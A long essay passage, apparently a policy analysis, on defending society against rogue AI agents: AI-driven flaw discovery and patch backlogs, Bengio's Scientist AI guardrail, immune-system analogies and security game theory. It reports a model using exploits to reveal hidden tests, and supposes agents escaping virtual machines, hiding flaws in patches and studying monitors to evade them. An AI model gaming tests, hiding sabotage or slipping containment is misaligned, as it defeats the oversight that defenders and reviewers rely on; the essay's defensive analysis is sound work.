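AI companies then began giving defenders early access to models they considered too dangerous for general release. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. OpenAI followed in May with Daybreak, which gives vetted security teams more permissive models than the public gets, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) explains.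 Daybreak's open-source branch, Patch the Planet, pairs the models with engineers from Trail of Bits and other companies.

Finding flaws has since become much easier than getting them fixed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, and Trail of Bits keeps one for Patch the Planet.

| Programme | Flaws | Fixed | Who had to accept the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 54 found | 43 (80%) | Nobody outside the competition |
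| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 reported | 629 (12%) | The software's maintainers |
| Patch the Planet, undated tally | 2,036 reported | 466 (23%) | The maintainers, often with a patch already written for them |

Patch the Planet may do better because its engineers validate findings and write patches before they approach the maintainers, though the two programmes differ in other ways.

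Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security companies had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a message on the security site Openwall (2026). Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if nobody reported another.

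The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be wrong, and others may be too minor to fix. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger as high or critical, whereas the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, also found that the ledger listed 202 fixes when Anthropic's headline figure was 421. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. But even with a generous allowance for errors, maintainers would have far more real flaws than they can handle.

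Many widely used programs depend on a handful of people. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research which found that in 94 per cent of the projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In March 2026 HackerOne, a company that pays people for reporting flaws, paused its programme for core internet software because maintainers could not keep up. Companies that own their code patch it faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a less capable Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

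### Checking the machine's work

A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, by Cyber Challenge winners Team Atlanta, has a separate category for patches that compile, pass the tests and stop the crash without correctly fixing the flaw. The team had to look for these by hand, which took so much work that they ran each experiment only once.

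In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68 per cent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so human review is inconsistent.

The most pessimistic figure comes from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the password company 1Password. Its researchers gave models a mixture of right and wrong information about complex new flaws, and only 26 per cent of the resulting patches removed the flaw without causing other damage. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the study has no human baseline, that its automatic grader was wrong about a third of the time, and that human maintainers shipped faulty fixes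 for two of the same programs. Trail of Bits, which works with OpenAI on patching, also disputes the result. The criticism is fair, and the figure is a poor guide to how AI compares with people, but it is still a reason to review AI patches before installing them.

Reviewing a patch doesn't require an agent, because the code doesn't change during the review and no attacker can respond. Review still needs skilled people, and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes ways to use their time better. Simple AI tools can recognise duplicate reports, and a written account of what a project considers a security problem greatly reduces false alarms.

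### Builders that are agents

Most of the AI systems that find and patch flaws are agents. In Patch the Planet's first week, engineers told OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs, but not how to find them. It built a complete fuzzing laboratory in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that this would have taken an expert two to three weeks. On 12 November 2026, OpenAI presented two more agent-based products, one to automate penetration tests and one to prepare patches, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026).

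The premise as stated is therefore false for software, because defenders rely heavily on agents to find flaws at this scale. But the argument's conclusion may still hold, since it rules out only an AI with its own authority to hunt rogue agents. A patching agent works on a copy of the code and produces a patch that people can inspect before using it. Its work doesn't require authority to enter strangers' computers or switch off servers. Its owners can shut it down when it has finished, and the patch will keep working.

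These limits depend on containment, however, and several of the unauthorised intrusions of 2026 began in security tests. Trail of Bits now warns that an ordinary virtual machine, a computer simulated inside another, may not hold a sufficiently advanced agent. An agent could also hide a new flaw in a patch, much as Kokotajlo feared that misaligned AIs would build poor defences on purpose. It would be more defensible to assume that people can build the defences with agents they confine and whose work they check. This would rely less on non-agentic AI but add work for human reviewers, who are already overloaded.

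### Vaccines, antibodies and antivirals

In biology, non-agentic tools can provide much of the benefit of AI. In February 2020 researchers at the British company BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might help Covid patients, using software that connects findings from the medical literature. Within weeks of the outbreak, they suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. American regulators authorised it for emergency use in November, and later trials confirmed that it reduced deaths. Most of the nine months before authorisation went on testing, although doctors already prescribed the drug.

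AI has made faster progress with antibodies, the proteins that stick to a virus and can stop it from entering cells. Thomas Desautels and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had repaired an antibody that no longer worked well against the Omicron variant of Covid. They used computers to search more than 10^17 possible versions and selected 376 to test in the laboratory. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery claimed that about 16 per cent of the antibodies its model designed from scratch bound to their targets, compared with usually less than 0.1 per cent for older methods. Binding to a target is only the first step towards a medicine.

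Agents can do this work too. In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in 2025, a team of AI agents with different scientific roles designed 92 small antibodies against Covid. Two of them bound better to recent variants. The agents used existing protein-design tools that human scientists could also have run, and humans did the laboratory tests.

Vaccine design was already quick before modern AI. Moderna settled the sequence for its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. SKYCovione, a Korean Covid vaccine built on a computer-designed protein, was not approved until June 2022, almost two and a half years after the genome was published. Trials take time because researchers must wait for enough volunteers to be exposed to the virus, and no AI can speed that up. Manufacturing adds further delay. In early 2021 Pfizer took about 110 days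 to make a batch of its vaccine and hoped to cut that to 60.

Moderna's two-day vaccine design also depended on years of earlier research into the proteins of related coronaviruses. AI can probably save the most time on this kind of research, by helping scientists prepare vaccine candidates for each family of viruses before an outbreak. The scientists can check the designs at their own pace, and no part of the process has to act against an attacker.

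### Proved code and safer languages

Operators of pumps and power stations often keep control equipment for decades and rarely patch it, so they would benefit from software that has fewer flaws when it is installed. One way to get it is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

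The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. The program had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. DARPA later funded its use in an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers given control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the rest.

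AI could greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs, and people would not have to trust it, because a small separate program checks every step. A proof with a mistake or a deliberate flaw fails the check, whether a tool or an agent wrote it. The human reviewers would then need to read only the specification.

The checker may still have bugs, such as the one Trail of Bits found in Lean, a popular proof checker. The specification may also leave something out. For example, a pump controller that provably obeys every authorised command will also obey an intruder who has the right password.

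A cheaper remedy is to rewrite old programs in a safer language. Much basic software is written in C and C++, which let a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70 per cent of their serious vulnerabilities to such errors. These errors also account for about two-thirds of the public vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard. The language Rust rules out most of these errors before the program can run.

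Google has shown that switching to safer programming languages works, though mainly by using them for new code. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Translating existing code is harder, because the new version must preserve every behaviour that other programs rely on. In 2024 DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to automate translation from C to Rust. Engineers can check a translation by feeding the same inputs to the old and new versions and comparing the results. Trail of Bits used AI to compare different cryptographic libraries in this way and found several flaws. Installing translated code is slower, since the owner of a waterworks, for example, must test the new controller software and choose a time to stop the pumps.

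### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is the most prominent plan for an AI that would be highly capable without being an agent. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by combining what the theories predict:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose engineers want to know whether a patch will break their pump controls. One theory of how the controls work has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 10 per cent chance of failure. The other has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 60 per cent chance. A non-agentic AI that weighs both theories would estimate the chance of failure at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, or 25 per cent. A system that used only the likelier theory would estimate 10 per cent, and the engineers might install the patch too readily.

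In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compares current models to actors, because developers train the models to imitate people and then to please them. He wants to train a system more like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they do. If a job applicant writes "I agree with you", the training data would record that the applicant claimed to agree, and the system would have to work out whether the claim was true.

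Bengio proposes two uses for non-agentic AI. In research, the system would suggest and weigh hypotheses, including some about how to build safer AI. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit. Bengio points out that predicting harm requires understanding but no goals, so the guardrail need not be another agent that might deceive its owners.

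The limit has to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If each of 10,000 actions has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing disaster, the overall chance is about 10 per cent. The guardrail also protects people only from agents whose operators install it, and someone who releases an agent built on a downloaded model will leave it out. The guardrail can therefore reduce the number of rogue agents, but it cannot defend a target against those that exist.

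Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million to develop the idea. He presented key requirements for the design in a conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have demonstrated a Scientist AI that could compete with the leading agents, so people who want to harden software now have to use agents or weaker tools. Even a finished version would not be safe in every setting, because anyone could repeatedly ask it for the best next step and have a simple program carry out the answers.

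### Racing against agents

Tools are at a disadvantage because they have to wait for people. In another essay, Gwern argued that agents will outperform tools because they can act without a human in the loop and choose for themselves what to compute and learn. A rogue agent might try thousands of attacks in the time it takes a maintainer to read one report.

The usual reply is that defenders harden systems before the attack, when speed matters less. This is convincing for an air filter or a formally verified operating system, which works just as well against a faster opponent. It is less convincing for patches, because publishing a fix starts a race between attackers and everyone who has yet to install it. According to The Hacker News, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported that ten unrelated people had found the same bug within six weeks, and that AI can turn a published patch into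 a working attack in 30 minutes.

Defenders with early access to the best models get only a short head start. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. At the pace of mid-2026, maintainers could need years to clear the backlog from Anthropic's scans alone. Having AI do the review as well would speed up the work, but for ordinary patches it would remove the human check that makes a confined agent acceptable. Proofs avoid this trade-off where engineers can write a good specification, so they are worth the effort for the most important software.

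### The money for defence

OpenAI has made the largest recent commitment, offering $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and others. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security. Bengio and colleagues expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which implies roughly $500 billion or more. OpenAI's subsidised access is worth about 0.2 per cent of $500 billion, and its open-source support about 0.003 per cent.

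No one has a reliable total for spending on resilience, and the comparison depends on what is included. The research company Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026, most of which would have some value against rogue agents. Air filters and spare transformers come out of other budgets.

The kind of spending matters as well as the amount. Subsidised access mostly buys computing, which helps to find flaws and draft patches, but maintainers are short of time. OpenAI's entire $17 million would pay 85 engineers for one year at $200,000 each. Anthropic promises in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

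## Static defences against an attacker that learns

The third premise of the argument for resilience is that people can update their defences as fast as attackers learn. A defence that stays the same while the attacker tries new methods can become useless even if nobody damages it.

The human body faces the same problem. A human generation lasts about 25 years, while some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, which gives them more than 600,000 generations in that time to evolve a way past human defences. The body copes by combining defences present at birth with others that change throughout life.

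### Innate and adaptive immunity

Innate immunity starts with barriers. Skin keeps most microbes out, mucus traps them, and an enzyme in tears and saliva breaks down the walls of bacteria. A microbe that gets through meets cells with receptors for molecular patterns that many microbes share, such as lipopolysaccharide, a molecule in the outer membrane of a large group of bacteria. Most of these bacteria cannot survive without it. People inherit the genes for these receptors, so newborns already have them. Once a receptor binds to a microbe, the cell may swallow the microbe and release chemicals that cause inflammation and attract other cells. This response takes minutes to hours, according to *‘Cannibalism’ of exogenous DNA sequences*.

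Adaptive immunity takes days or weeks. *Review of the Amphibian Immune Response to Chytridiomycosis, and Future Directions* describes the main steps, which are much the same in humans:

1. White blood cells called B and T cells shuffle segments of their receptor genes at random as they develop. This produces millions of different receptors, most of which will never meet a microbe they fit.
2. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where most of those that bind strongly to the body's own proteins die.
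3. When a microbe invades, the few cells whose receptors happen to fit it bind to it. They become active only if other cells also send them a second signal, which usually depends on the innate system having detected trouble.
4. The active cells multiply. B cells also mutate their receptor genes as they divide, and those that bind best multiply most.
5. Most of these cells die after the infection, but some survive for years as memory cells and respond faster if the microbe returns.

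Much of the delay comes from the time immune cells take to multiply. If 100 cells fit the microbe and the body needs a million, they have to double about 13 times, which takes more than four days at eight hours per doubling. Meanwhile, the innate system has to hold back the infection. Immunologists now see the innate and adaptive systems as closely linked, according to *Therapies Targeting Trained Immune Cells in Inflammatory and Autoimmune Diseases*.

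### Which defence pays against which threat

The body can maintain only a limited number of immune cells. In *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014) calculated how the body should divide these cells among possible infections. Suppose a pathogen causes a share Q of all infections, and a share P of the cells carry receptors that fit it. On average, the pathogen then meets 1/P cells before one recognises it. If harm grows in proportion to that number, the expected harm is proportional to the sum of Q/P over all pathogens, which is lowest when P is proportional to the square root of Q.

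For example, if one pathogen causes 90 per cent of infections and another causes 10 per cent, the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best split is 75 per cent of receptors for the common pathogen and 25 per cent for the rare one. The expected harm is 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6. It would be 2 if the body divided its receptors either equally or 90 to 10. The best defence therefore gives a rare threat more than a proportional share of resources, but less than an equal share.

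The best split is more equal when harm accelerates. If harm grows with the cube of the number of encounters, P should be proportional to the fourth root of Q, so a pathogen 81 times as common as another should get only three times as many receptors. But if harm levels off, it can be best to have no receptors for the rarest pathogens.

In *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (2015), Mayer, Mora and colleagues asked when an organism should maintain a defence permanently and when it should build one on demand. In their model, a pathogen that is absent appears in the next generation with probability α, and one that is present disappears with probability β. These determine how often it is present (π) and how many generations its comings and goings typically take (τ):

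π = α / (α + β)

τ = −1 / ln(1 − α − β)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the pathogen is present in a quarter of generations and τ is about 2. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.03, it is still present in a quarter of generations, but τ is about 24, so it comes and goes much more slowly.

Infection reduces the number of an organism's offspring. Protection limits this loss, but maintaining protection also reduces the number of offspring, even when the pathogen is absent, and better protection reduces it more. Organisms can inherit protection, gain it at random or acquire it in response to the pathogen. Mayer and colleagues looked for the strategies that make a population grow fastest in the long run and found four main ones, with mixtures in between.

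| | Frequent pathogen | Rare pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Comes and goes quickly | Innate: maintain strong protection at all times | Adaptive: keep a few suitable cells and multiply them when needed |
| Persists for generations | Bet-hedging: switch protection on and off at random, so that some organisms have it | CRISPR-like: acquire protection on contact and pass it on |

CRISPR is a bacterial defence that stores pieces of a virus's DNA, which the bacterium's descendants use to recognise the virus.

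In the model, organisms do best with several kinds of defence at once because they face many kinds of pathogen. By analogy, a company should protect itself permanently against password guessing, which happens every day, but keep a small team that it can quickly enlarge for rare attacks. However, the pathogens in the model appear at random, regardless of the organism's defences. Mayer and colleagues left for future work the case where pathogens evolve in response to their hosts. A rogue agent can examine the defences before choosing its method, so the frequency of each kind of attack depends partly on what the defender does.

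### Immune systems for computers

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues adapted the censoring of T cells to detect changes to files. Many antivirus programs of the time searched for patterns from known viruses, so they missed new ones. Forrest and colleagues instead wanted to detect anything that was not part of the original file. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji describes their work as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

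Their program divided a file into segments of 32 bits. It then generated random strings of the same length and discarded any that matched a segment, meaning that at least eight consecutive bits were the same in the same positions. The strings that remained served as detectors. None of them matched the original file, so a match later on meant that something had changed. Two random strings match with a probability of about 0.05, so 46 detectors should miss a random change to one segment with probability

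(1 − 0.05)^46 ≈ 0.09

In the experiments, 46 detectors caught 84 per cent of random changes to a file of 128 segments. Against a real virus, with a slightly stricter matching rule, ten detectors caught the infection in all 100 trials. Each computer had its own random detectors, so one computer might catch a change that another missed. If five computers each independently miss 10 per cent of changes, all five will miss only one change in 100,000.

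The drawback was that the work of finding detectors grew exponentially with the size of the file, because a longer file rules out more random strings. The program needed 69 attempts to find 46 detectors for a file of eight segments, but almost 35,000 for one of 128 segments. The problem was far worse for network traffic. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008) describes a test on 20 minutes of traffic in which the detectors caught less than 16 per cent of each attack. The researchers estimated that catching 80 per cent would require 600 million detectors, which would take 1,429 years to generate.

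*On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) concluded that engineers had copied the immune system too naively and that negative selection was unsuitable for detecting network intrusions. The basic method also did not update its definition of normal. Normal network activity changes over time, and the resulting false alarms could cripple a system (*Artificial Immune Systems*, 2010). Negative selection has survived in other uses, including industrial fault detection and spam filtering (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021, *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the last decade*).

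Forrest had more success monitoring running programs. Programs make system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. A mail server makes them in a fairly regular order, and many attacks disturb that order. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) describes how the monitor learned which short sequences of calls were normal for each program, and how the company Sana Security sold a product based on the method. Attackers later learned to imitate normal behaviour.

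One version of the monitor, called pH, slowed suspicious programs down instead of stopping them. An isolated odd call caused an imperceptible delay, but the delay grew exponentially with the number of odd calls in a cluster, so a real attack could take hours or days. This made false alarms less harmful and gave humans time to intervene.

### Learning without a planner

Adaptive immunity solves, without planning, problems that none of the organism's ancestors met. Cells vary at random, and those that fit the invader multiply. Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that, in their model, simple competition between cells could produce the best mix of receptors. *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (2018) extends this to learning, showing that changing the numbers of a few kinds of cell after each infection comes close to the best possible statistical prediction of future infections.

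A defence can adapt without a goal-directed agent. For example, many of the fuzzers used to find software flaws make random changes to a program's inputs, keep the inputs that reach new parts of its code and change those again. Google's free fuzzing service had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2023, mostly before AI agents could do such work.

But fuzzing only looks for flaws in the defender's own software, whereas adaptive immunity destroys what it finds, which makes it a form of interdiction. Its false positives cause autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Nathalie Conrad and colleagues studied the health records of 22 million people in Britain and found in 2023 that 19 autoimmune diseases together affected about one person in ten. Security software can make the same kind of mistake. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's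 antivirus program misidentified an essential part of Windows as a virus and disabled thousands of computers, and some hospitals in Rhode Island had to postpone operations.

Even an accurate defender will make many such mistakes if attacks are rare. Suppose it checks a million programs a day, ten of which are malicious, and it catches 99 per cent of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, only about ten of them real. If it deletes everything it flags, it will destroy about 100 harmless programs for every malicious one. A defender that can delete programs therefore needs either a far lower rate of false alarms or a milder first response, such as the delays that pH imposed.

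### An attacker that can study its defender

Pathogens vary at random, without any knowledge of the body's defences, and each variation is tested only in a living host. This can still be enough to overcome the immune system. HIV, for example, mutates so quickly that antibodies usually lag behind it, and without treatment most infected people eventually develop AIDS.

Besides varying its attacks at random, an AI agent can read about a security product, obtain a copy and practise against it where no defender is watching. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using exploits to reveal a hidden set of tests, which is some evidence that agents already investigate the checks they face. An immune system learns from failed infections as well as successful ones, but a defender learns nothing from attempts the agent makes on its own computers.

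The defence that works best against random threats may do worse than an equal split when the attacker knows how the defence is allocated. If 75% of receptors recognise a common threat and 25% recognise a rare one, an attacker that knows this will always use the rare threat. It will then be recognised after meeting an average of 1/0.25 = 4 receptors, compared with 2 if the split were equal.

Evolved defences also allow losses that a society would not accept. People's immune systems differ, so some people are likely to survive a new disease even if many others die. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population without wiping it out, but a government could not consider a defence successful if it lost a third of its cities.

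Randomness and variety remain useful against an attacker that studies its targets, because what it learns about one target may not apply to the next. When Forrest and colleagues compared the same printing program at two universities, only 29 per cent of the call sequences that were normal at one were also normal at the other. An agent that had learned to look normal at one would probably have stood out at the other.

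Li and Zhu go much further, arguing that static rules and perimeters cannot cope with attackers that reason, so the defence should consist of AI agents that reason too. For example, a defender that finds an intruder on one computer may have to choose between isolating the computer at once, which reveals that the intruder has been noticed, and watching to learn what the intruder wants. A defence that only varies at random cannot make this choice well, because the right choice depends on the intruder's intentions. Human analysts already adapt in this way, so the case for giving such decisions to an agent depends on whether humans are too slow.

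### How fast repairs must be

A simple rule from queueing theory gives the speed that repairs would need. If discoveries and repairs are in balance,

open weaknesses = weaknesses discovered per month × months each one stays open

If people discover 20 new weaknesses a month in a company's systems and each stays open for two months, 40 are open at any time. If AI raises discovery to 100 a month and repairs still take two months, 200 will be open. To keep the number at 40, the company would have to repair each one in about 12 days.

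The company also has to repair 100 weaknesses a month instead of 20. If its staff can still repair only 20, the backlog grows by 80 a month and repairs take longer and longer to reach. Open-source maintainers are already in this position.

Keeping the number of open weaknesses at 40 may not be enough. If an agent has an independent 5 per cent chance of being able to exploit each one, it has an 87 per cent chance of being able to exploit at least one. With 20 weaknesses the chance is still 64 per cent, and with ten it is 40 per cent. A company that cannot get the number close to zero needs other defences behind the first.

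Organisations were too slow to fix software flaws even before AI agents became good at exploiting them. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The security company Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a new flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019.

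Automatic updates follow preset rules and can install patches within hours without an AI agent, but they can spread a bad update just as fast. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A company can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first, though the rest stay exposed while it checks for problems.

Defenders can also get ahead by repairing flaws similar to the one they have just found. The immune system appears to do something like this. *Affinity maturation for an optimal balance between long-term immune coverage* (2021) presents a model in which a single type of memory cell is enough if a virus changes little between infections. If the virus changes more, the body does better with a variety of cells that also fit likely future versions. Software companies often fix only the flaw they have found. Maddie Stone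 of Google's security research team reported in June 2022 that at least nine of the 18 previously unknown flaws attackers had exploited so far that year were variants of flaws companies had already patched.

The surge in discoveries may be temporary if old software contains a limited number of flaws. A program with 600 flaws would have none left after six months if its owners fixed 100 a month and introduced no new ones. But owners keep adding code, so fixing every flaw is most realistic for small programs that rarely change.

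### Defences that do not have to keep up

So the third premise looks false for much ordinary software at recent repair speeds. But some defences do not depend on it, because no new attack method can defeat them within the limits of what they protect.

Formally verified code is one static defence that can hold against an attacker that learns, because no input can break a property engineers have proved. The guarantee lasts as long as the program stays the same and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

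Physical disconnection works in a similar way. A waterworks that wants to send sensor readings to head office without letting anyone send commands back can use a data diode, which has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other. Data can travel in just one direction, and no software can change that. Staff still have to bring in updates some other way, and an attacker may hide in those, as Stuxnet showed.

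The most durable option is to remove the hazard, because no attacker, however intelligent, can release a substance that is no longer there. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz put the principle in 1978 as "what you don't have, can't leak". Before the attacks of September 2001, the Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, DC, kept railway wagons of liquid chlorine on site. A leak could have sent a deadly cloud over the city. Within weeks of the attacks, the plant began replacing the chlorine with a form of bleach that cannot produce such a cloud just by leaking.

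Removal is possible only where people can do without the dangerous thing or find a safer substitute. A sewage works can switch to bleach, but a hospital cannot do without its patients' records, and a bank cannot disconnect from its customers. Hospitals and banks have to keep repairing their systems, and they need a way to limit the damage when an attacker finds a weakness before they repair it.

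## Protecting many targets from a strategic attacker

Few societies have the resources to protect every target well, so defenders have to decide which ones get the most protection. This is harder against an attacker than against a natural hazard such as a flood, because an attacker can react to the decision and, on finding one waterworks well guarded, try another. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help defenders work out where such an attacker will strike and how to divide their protection.

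### Two targets and one strike

Suppose a power station is worth 10 to a society and a pumping station is worth 4. The defender has one unit of protection to divide between them. An attack on a station that gets a share x of the unit fails with probability x, so the expected loss from the attack is the station's value times (1 − x).

If the danger is an accident equally likely to hit either station, the power station should get the whole unit, because protection prevents more loss there. Half of all accidents then do no harm and the other half cause a loss of 4, so the average loss is 2.

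An attacker who saw this arrangement would always hit the pumping station, and the loss would be 4. An even split would be worse still, because the attacker would choose the power station, for an expected loss of 10 × 0.5 = 5. The defender does best by making the two targets equally attractive:

10 × (1 − x) = 4 × x

This gives x = 10/14, so the power station gets about 0.71 of the unit and the pumping station 0.29. The expected loss is 2.86 whichever station the attacker chooses.

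This is a simple Stackelberg security game. The defender first commits to an allocation, then the attacker observes it and strikes wherever the expected gain is highest. The example assumes the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

The same numbers apply if the only protection is a single guard. A guard who always stood at the power station would leave the society with a loss of 4. If the guard instead chooses where to stand at random each morning, with a 71 per cent chance of choosing the power station, the expected loss falls to 2.86, provided the attacker knows the odds but not the day's choice.

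### More targets than protection

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, worked out how to allocate protection among any number of sites. In the simplest case, the defender protects the most attractive site until it is no more attractive than the second, then protects both until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out. In the example, the first 0.6 of the unit goes to the power station, which lowers its expected loss to 4. The remaining 0.4 is split between both stations so that their expected losses stay equal.

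This works badly when there are many similar targets. If there are 100 pumping stations worth 4 each, the power station gets about 0.6 of the unit and each pumping station gets 0.004. Protecting the pumping stations takes two-fifths of the budget but reduces the expected loss only from 4 to 3.98.

Powell also considered a defender who can spend on border security, intelligence or operations against terrorists, which protect every site at once if they succeed. Suppose that spending the whole unit on such interdiction would stop the attacker half the time, and that smaller amounts would stop proportionally fewer attacks. With only two targets, the defender should spend nothing on interdiction. With 101 targets, the defender should spend 0.6 on the power station and 0.4 on interdiction, which stops 20 per cent of attacks and lowers the expected loss to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Interdiction becomes better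 value as the number of targets grows, because the defender has to pay for hardening at every site.

The best strategy also depends on the attacker's strength. Hausken and Zhuang (2011) modelled a government that can either attack a terrorist group's resources or defend against its attacks. When the group has few resources, the government does best by destroying enough of them to deter an attack and spending nothing on defence.

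Powell's third case combines a deliberate threat with a natural one, for example bioterrorism with new diseases. Natural outbreaks do not shift in response to defences, so measures that work against both, such as air filters, are still useful if terrorists switch to another kind of attack.

### An attacker with unknown preferences

Attackers may not value targets as defenders do. A terrorist group might prefer a famous monument to a target where an attack would do more damage, and a rogue AI agent might care more about a data centre than a crowded stadium. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) presents a model that allows for this difference, which Bier (2005) had already explained in a paper of the same name. The defender first divides resources among the targets, knowing only how likely the attacker is to have various preferences. The attacker sees this allocation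 and then strikes one target.

In this model, leaving a target undefended can be the best choice. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the attacker is interested only in the power station, and otherwise the attacker values both stations as the defender does. If the power station gets the whole unit, an attacker interested only in that station achieves nothing, while one who values both causes a loss of 4 at the pumping station. The average loss is 2, compared with 2.86 for the earlier split. Leaving the pumping station undefended is best whenever the chance that the attacker is interested only in the power station is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

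Extra protection can also do harm, even if it is free. Suppose the attacker values both stations equally, and the power station stops 50 per cent of attacks and the pumping station 30 per cent. The attacker chooses the pumping station, and the defender's expected loss is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If a free upgrade lets the pumping station stop 60 per cent of attacks, the attacker switches to the power station and the expected loss rises to 10 × 0.5 = 5. Bier therefore suggests that occasional small attacks may be a sign of a successful defence.

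Private owners make the problem worse, because each gains by making someone else the easier target. Bier describes a "security race" in which separate owners together spend more than a single defender would, partly to push attacks onto each other. In computer security, owners can instead tend to spend too little, because an owner who keeps out a virus also protects the machines it would have infected next but gets no reward for this. A rogue agent that copies itself could create both effects, since a well-protected company would deflect it towards others but also deny it a base from which to attack them.

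Bier and colleagues found that the defender should usually make its allocation public, because visible protection steers the attacker away from the most valuable targets. But Bier acknowledges that an airline with too few air marshals for every flight should not reveal which flights have them, and that a computer network may benefit from decoys that look valuable. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell studied a defender who worries that spending more on an especially vulnerable site will reveal its weakness to the attacker. The defender often does best to spend as if the site were ordinary, unless weak sites are also the easiest to improve.

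### Colonel Blotto

In some conflicts, neither side can see the other's preparations. The mathematician Émile Borel described a game of this kind in 1921, later known as Colonel Blotto. Two commanders simultaneously divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever has more troops at a battlefield wins it.

No fixed plan is safe. If two equal armies fight over three battlefields and one spreads its troops evenly, the other can put half its troops on each of two battlefields and win both. Each commander therefore has to choose at random among many plans.

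Brian Roberson published a general solution in 2006. A much weaker army should abandon some battlefields, chosen at random, and concentrate on the rest. With half as many troops as its opponent, it can still win a quarter of the battlefields on average, or five out of 20. The stronger side would be satisfied with this in an ordinary war, but not if the battlefields were nuclear power stations and it had to hold all of them.

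### Including recovery in the game

In all these games, a successful attack simply destroys the target's value. In reality, operators reroute power, use spare capacity and make repairs. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, included these responses in what they call a defender-attacker-defender model. The defender first chooses which parts of a system to harden. The attacker sees this and destroys the parts whose loss will cost the most. The operators then run what remains as cheaply as possible. The best defence solves

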